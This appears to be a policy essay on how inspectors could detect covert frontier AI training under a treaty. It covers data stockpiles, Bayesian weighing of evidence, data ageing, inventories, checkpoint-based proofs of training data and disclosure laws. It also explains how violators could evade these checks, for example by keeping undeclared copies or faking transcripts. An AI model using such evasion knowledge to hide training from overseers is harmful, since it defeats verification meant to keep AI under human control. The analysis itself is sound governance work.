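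HPLT 3.0 takes up about 50 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could download in under five days. Fluent speakers who checked samples found leftover menus, cut-off passages or similar flaws in an estimated 29 to 43 percent of the English documents. A developer who filtered the corpus as strictly as Ultra-FineWeb filtered FineWeb would keep only about 2 trillion tokens. Still, some developers, such as Motif 3's, already rely mainly on public data.

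A company with a popular chatbot also has records of its users' conversations. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that OpenAI's public summary of its training data mentions trillions of tokens from public sources, partners and user contributions. A service with 10 million daily users would produce about 7 trillion tokens a year, assuming 2,000 tokens per user per day. A model would have written most of that text, which limits its value for pretraining, but the records also show what people ask for and when they reject an answer. The operator accumulates these records just by running its permitted service, so a cutoff date would not stop the collection from growing unless the agreement also limited how long the operator could keep each record.

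Trained models may matter most. A finished model's parameters contain what it learned from its corpus, so a project that continues training it needs hardly any pretraining text. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an established developer also has unpublished ones. The draft treaty caps such further training, but a project willing to break the main limit would presumably break this cap too.

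The table shows how each stockpile affects the evidence. These judgments are inferences from what each kind of data work involves.

| Stockpile | Traces it removes | Traces that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Own past crawls and purchases | Most crawling, licenses and bulk orders for books | Updates for code and news, records of the original deals |
| Public archives and open corpora | Most crawling and text extraction, some filtering | A download that thousands of researchers also make, orders for specialist data |
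| User records | Some orders for ratings and sample questions | Internal records of what the service keeps |
| Trained models | Nearly all collection of pretraining text | Expert answers, new environments, distillation requests |

### The example recalculated

In the earlier example, finding a trace that appeared in 30 percent of covert runs and 1 percent of innocent cases raised the probability of a covert run from 2 to 38 percent.

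Suppose instead that all operators of covert runs have stockpiles, and only 3 percent of them leave the trace. Among 10,000 facilities, 6 of the 200 guilty ones would show it, along with 98 innocent ones. A facility with the trace would then have a 6 in 104 chance of hiding a run, or about 6 percent. Finding no trace at a facility would barely lower the authority's suspicion, from 2 percent to 1.96 percent.

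In practice, some violators would have a stockpile and others would not. The authority would have to use an average, weighted by how common stockpiles are:

| Share of violators with a stockpile | Covert runs that leave the trace | Suspicion after finding it | Suspicion after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 38% | 1.4% |
| Half | 16.5% | 25% | 1.7% |
| 90 percent | 5.7% | 10% | 1.9% |
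| All | 3% | 6% | 2.0% |

Innocent operators may also have stockpiles and collect less because of them. If their rate fell tenfold too, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio would stay at 30, and a trace would again raise the suspicion to 38 percent. But the authority would still find only 6 of the 200 violators. A stockpile always makes traces rarer, but its effect on how strong each trace is as evidence depends on how much less innocent operators collect.

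The calculation applies to each kind of trace separately. Old web text doesn't replace an order for new environments, so an order that had a likelihood ratio of, say, 30 still has it. Inspectors who expect violators to have stockpiles should therefore look less for bulk collection and more for things that a stockpile doesn't supply.

### How fast data ages

A stockpile doesn't cover events, software versions or research that appeared after the operator stopped adding to it. An operator that wants its model to learn a new specialty may have to license journals or hire experts. New training environments are probably the hardest thing to get from old material, because a stronger model needs harder tasks.

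How much old text harms a model is less clear. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web snapshots from different years. The models did worse on test material older or newer than their pretraining text. Further training on examples of the task did not remove the gap, which was wider than in models of 20 million parameters. If that trend continued, the gap would be wider still in a frontier model, but both sizes are tiny by today's standards and the result is three years old.

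The most thorough recent test is by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They took three web corpora and trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year's text. They then measured how well each model predicted text from every other year. Their measure was

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on year t itself, removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text.

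This confirms that text goes stale, but it probably exaggerates how much that would hurt a covert project. Each model saw only one year of text, whereas a real corpus covers many years up to its cutoff. Part of the change also came from changes in what Common Crawl collected rather than from the web itself. The number of hosts in FineWeb's educational subset doubled in 2017, when Common Crawl began visiting more sites.

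Ageing also affects tasks differently. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions from different dates. Both did worse on newer material when predicting which papers a scientific article would cite, but better on newer material when answering questions about the news. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested models limited to text from before various dates on a task about financial markets. Even the models with the earliest cutoffs did well, and further knowledge added little.

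Developers can repair some of the damage without new training. *TARDIS* (2025) describes a method that improved accuracy by up to 19.2 percent by correcting a model's internal representation of a text for changes in language over time. A model can also search the web for recent facts while it answers. Neither remedy would teach a model a new field of research. But the skills that matter most for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence are reasoning, programming and planning, and there seems to be no evidence that these depend much on recent web pages.

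Refreshing a corpus would also take little new text. At FineWeb's yield of 58 tokens per page, twelve Common Crawl snapshots of the latest size would supply about 1.5 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of DeepSeek's corpus. A stockpile would therefore become outdated slowly, and an operator could update its general text while leaving little trace. If data becomes better evidence the longer an agreement lasts, the most likely reason is that a covert project will need new expert work and new environments.

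### Why old crawls are gaining value

Websites have been closing to AI crawlers since 2023. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora. In April 2023, hardly any of the sites had robots.txt rules against AI crawlers. By April 2024, such rules covered more than 5 percent of all tokens in the corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains. The change among news sites has been larger. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 23 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023 and nearly 60 percent did by May 2025. Only 9 percent of the misinformation sites in the study barred any.

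Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, which obeys robots.txt. New public snapshots will therefore contain less good journalism than old ones. The snapshots have also become smaller. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts, and the August 2026 crawl had 18 percent fewer pages from 40.2 million hosts. The announcements don't explain the drop, which may be unrelated to blocking.

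AI-written pages also make recent crawls less attractive. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over FineWeb's educational subset and Nvidia's web corpus. The estimated share of machine-written text was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterward. The detector may make mistakes, but phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry," became more common over the same period. A developer can filter out some of this text, but a crawl from 2021 hardly needs such filtering, and no one can now make a new crawl of the web as it was in 2021.

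Both changes favor companies that crawled early. A company that starts now finds that more sites block crawlers and that the rest contain more machine-written text. Google has a further advantage because sites can hardly refuse its crawler. Chowdhury cites a Cloudflare estimate that Google can read about twice as much of the web as the leading AI companies can.

Starting early gives a limited advantage because much of the old web is public. Oepen and colleagues used 3.3 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020, so anyone who downloads their corpus gets a large amount of text from before ChatGPT. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that developers who respect websites' refusals lose almost no general knowledge in their models. Common Crawl has an interest in that conclusion, and general knowledge is the easiest kind to find elsewhere. Early crawlers probably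 keep their greatest advantage in specialist and news sites that have since closed.

Evidence of data collection is most likely to expose a newcomer and least likely to expose an established developer, which already holds training data and has the engineers and chips for a frontier run. A state can gain the same advantage by taking over its own companies' data stockpiles.

### Inventories and uranium accounting

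One reply is to make operators declare their data when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar procedure for chips, in which states report what they have, inspectors count it, and cameras or other devices then make sure that nothing leaves unnoticed. Inspectors have long kept similar accounts of nuclear material. For a given period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

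If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 540, the plant has to explain the missing 10, some of which may be measurement error. This accounting works because uranium moved to a secret site is no longer at the declared one.

Accounts of data balance whether or not an operator has kept an undeclared copy. If it declares 30 trillion tokens and later reports deleting 10 trillion, inspectors will count 20 trillion and find nothing missing, even if a copy of all 30 trillion exists elsewhere.

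An inventory could still be useful legally. If the agreement required operators to declare every corpus above a certain size, possessing an undeclared one would be a violation, as possessing an unregistered chip cluster is under the draft treaty. Inspectors would then not have to show what the text was for. Search companies and libraries would also have to declare a lot of text, but their declarations would help inspectors learn what innocent operators normally hold.

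Operators would object to showing rivals their data. They could instead deposit a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but inspectors could later use it to check whether a file is one the operator declared. Common Crawl never changes its archive files after writing them, so inspectors could also recognize exact copies by their hashes and limit their questions to the other files. But the hashes would no longer match once the operator had cleaned or mixed the text.

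An inventory is least informative about public data, because an operator that truthfully declared no text on the first day could download HPLT 3.0 within the week. It would be most informative about private crawls, licensed archives, and commissioned answers and environments.

### Inspecting data on monitored chips

Inspectors could also examine the data when a model trains on it, so a stockpile of text collected earlier would give the operator no protection. Scher proposes that operators log the data used in training on monitored chips and that inspectors review it, by automated means where possible.

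The rules would need to be simple enough to check. Scher expects that an agreement will have trouble defining which improvements in data are forbidden. One of his examples avoids this problem by limiting code to 5 percent of training tokens, to keep models from becoming good enough at programming to automate AI research. Inspectors can tell code from other text fairly easily. The limit would affect ordinary developers, since code made up about 17 percent of Llama 3's corpus.

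An operator with a covert run claims there is no training, so it submits no training data for review. Inspectors would have to detect the run from the chips' activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, let inspectors verify it, and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The registry can be less complete when the run to be ruled out is larger or the cluster is smaller. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft treaty's limit in 1.2 days, or 0.3 percent of a year, so its owner would have to account for 99.7 percent of the year's chip time to rule out a violation of that size. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster 120 days, so accounting for just over two thirds of the year would be enough. A cluster ten times bigger would finish that larger run in twelve days, and its owner would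 have to account for about 97 percent. Incomplete records could therefore rule out frontier runs at many sites, even if they could never prove full compliance.

None of this covers chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research.

### Proving what a model trained on

Even for a declared run, inspectors have to know that the data they see is the data the model trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the training code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals).

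Inspectors can then rerun the training between two checkpoints and check whether the result nearly matches. It won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments. If the operator had faked 5 percent of the segments, rerunning 50 would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

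A cheaper test can cover every segment. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on passage d

where W is the checkpoint and loss is the model's prediction error. In their experiments, which used GPT-2 and models of up to about a billion parameters, M was highest on average at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the passage. If the operator invents a checkpoint or lists the wrong data, the peak should be missing or in the wrong place.

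Inspectors can use the same effect to estimate how much of the declared data the operator left out of training. They measure how much M rises between two checkpoints for a sample of unseen passages, and find the threshold that 10 percent of those passages fall below. They then measure what share of the declared passages falls below it. Skipped passages should behave like unseen ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall below the threshold. If 5 percent of the declared passages do, the operator skipped at most about 5 ÷ 10, or half, of the declared passages. If 1 percent do, it skipped at most about a tenth.

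Choi and colleagues also require the operator to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting point and the order of the data, to keep it from constructing a false dataset that leads to the same model. Their methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run, but they are not provably secure and would almost certainly miss a change to a few passages. Inspectors would also see the operator's data and model in full.

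Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Baker and colleagues point out that the model produces the data while it trains, so the operator can't fix a random order beforehand. They think inspectors might solve this by verifying how the model generated the data, but researchers have done only limited testing of proofs of training data. Inspectors must also check the training code, because a program could produce the expected checkpoint without learning from the data. As developers move more computation into reinforcement learning, these methods work well for a smaller share of training.

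Cryptographers have proposed proofs that would keep the data secret. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system in which an institution such as a hospital certifies a dataset, and the model's provider attaches to each answer a proof that links it to that dataset. The proof reveals neither the data nor the model's parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of proof to tie further training of an existing model to declared sources and rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a sealed processor beside each AI chip that would record hashes of the training data and how much computation the chip does. The processor has no prototype, and its designers would still have to decide who holds the keys.

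All these methods test a model or chip that the inspectors can access. The operator of a covert run keeps the model to itself and provides no transcript or proof. The methods help catch a covert run only indirectly, by confirming what the declared runs did and so reducing the unexplained chip time.

If inspectors obtained a suspicious model, perhaps from a defector, they could test statistically whether it had been trained on particular text. The result would be weak proof, because low error on a passage may mean that the model was trained on it or that the passage is easy to predict. To tell which, inspectors would need to know how the model would behave if it had not been trained on the passage, and usually no version trained without it exists.

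### Limiting the spread of data

Governments could also keep stockpiles from growing. Scher suggests protecting the algorithms and data that AI companies have now, including high-quality reinforcement-learning environments. He cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design from the moment someone produces it. He expects such protection to delay covert projects at first but to give no lasting assurance, and any state that had already stolen some of the material would keep it.

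Restricting access to general web text would come too late, because thousands of people and institutions may already have copies of the open corpora. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection used in much early research on language models, is no longer online at its original source, but taking it down did not erase existing copies. Restricting new releases would also hurt the researchers who use them, including those who work on languages that large companies neglect.

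Environments and expert answers are better candidates. A small number of suppliers make many of them, they lose value as models improve, and a covert project can't replace them with old web pages. Keeping them out of public releases would also make traces more informative, because a project that couldn't download them would have to order them or hire more people to build them.

### What disclosure laws reveal

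Two laws already require AI developers to disclose something about their training data. One is California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to Californians, free or paid. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers must publish the general sources of their data, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and the size of the datasets as a range or an estimate. The law lists twelve categories of information but requires only a "high-level" summary. It doesn't define that term and provides no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

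Developers have used that freedom. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary that touches on each category and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies gave general descriptions without details of particular datasets. xAI sued to overturn the law. On 5 March a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the judge did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the advocacy group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected a ruling later in 2026.

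The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the web domains the provider scraped most heavily, and sizes in broad ranges. Inspectors would probably find the list of domains most useful, because they could compare it with website owners' logs.

Both laws have the same gaps when used as a baseline. Iraq had declared its hospitals' use of growth medium in kilograms, but a developer that reports "trillions of tokens" could have 2 trillion or 70 trillion. The disclosures also describe what went into a released model, so they omit text that the developer holds but hasn't used. Neither law covers a secret model or a state laboratory that offers nothing to the public.

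These summaries could still help by showing which kinds of source ordinary developers use, which is some evidence of how often an innocent operator would license news or keep its users' conversations. They also commit each company to a public account that later evidence might contradict. A verification authority would need a more detailed declaration to learn how much data each developer used. Since xAI went to court over a summary, developers would probably agree to provide full inventories only if inspectors kept them confidential.
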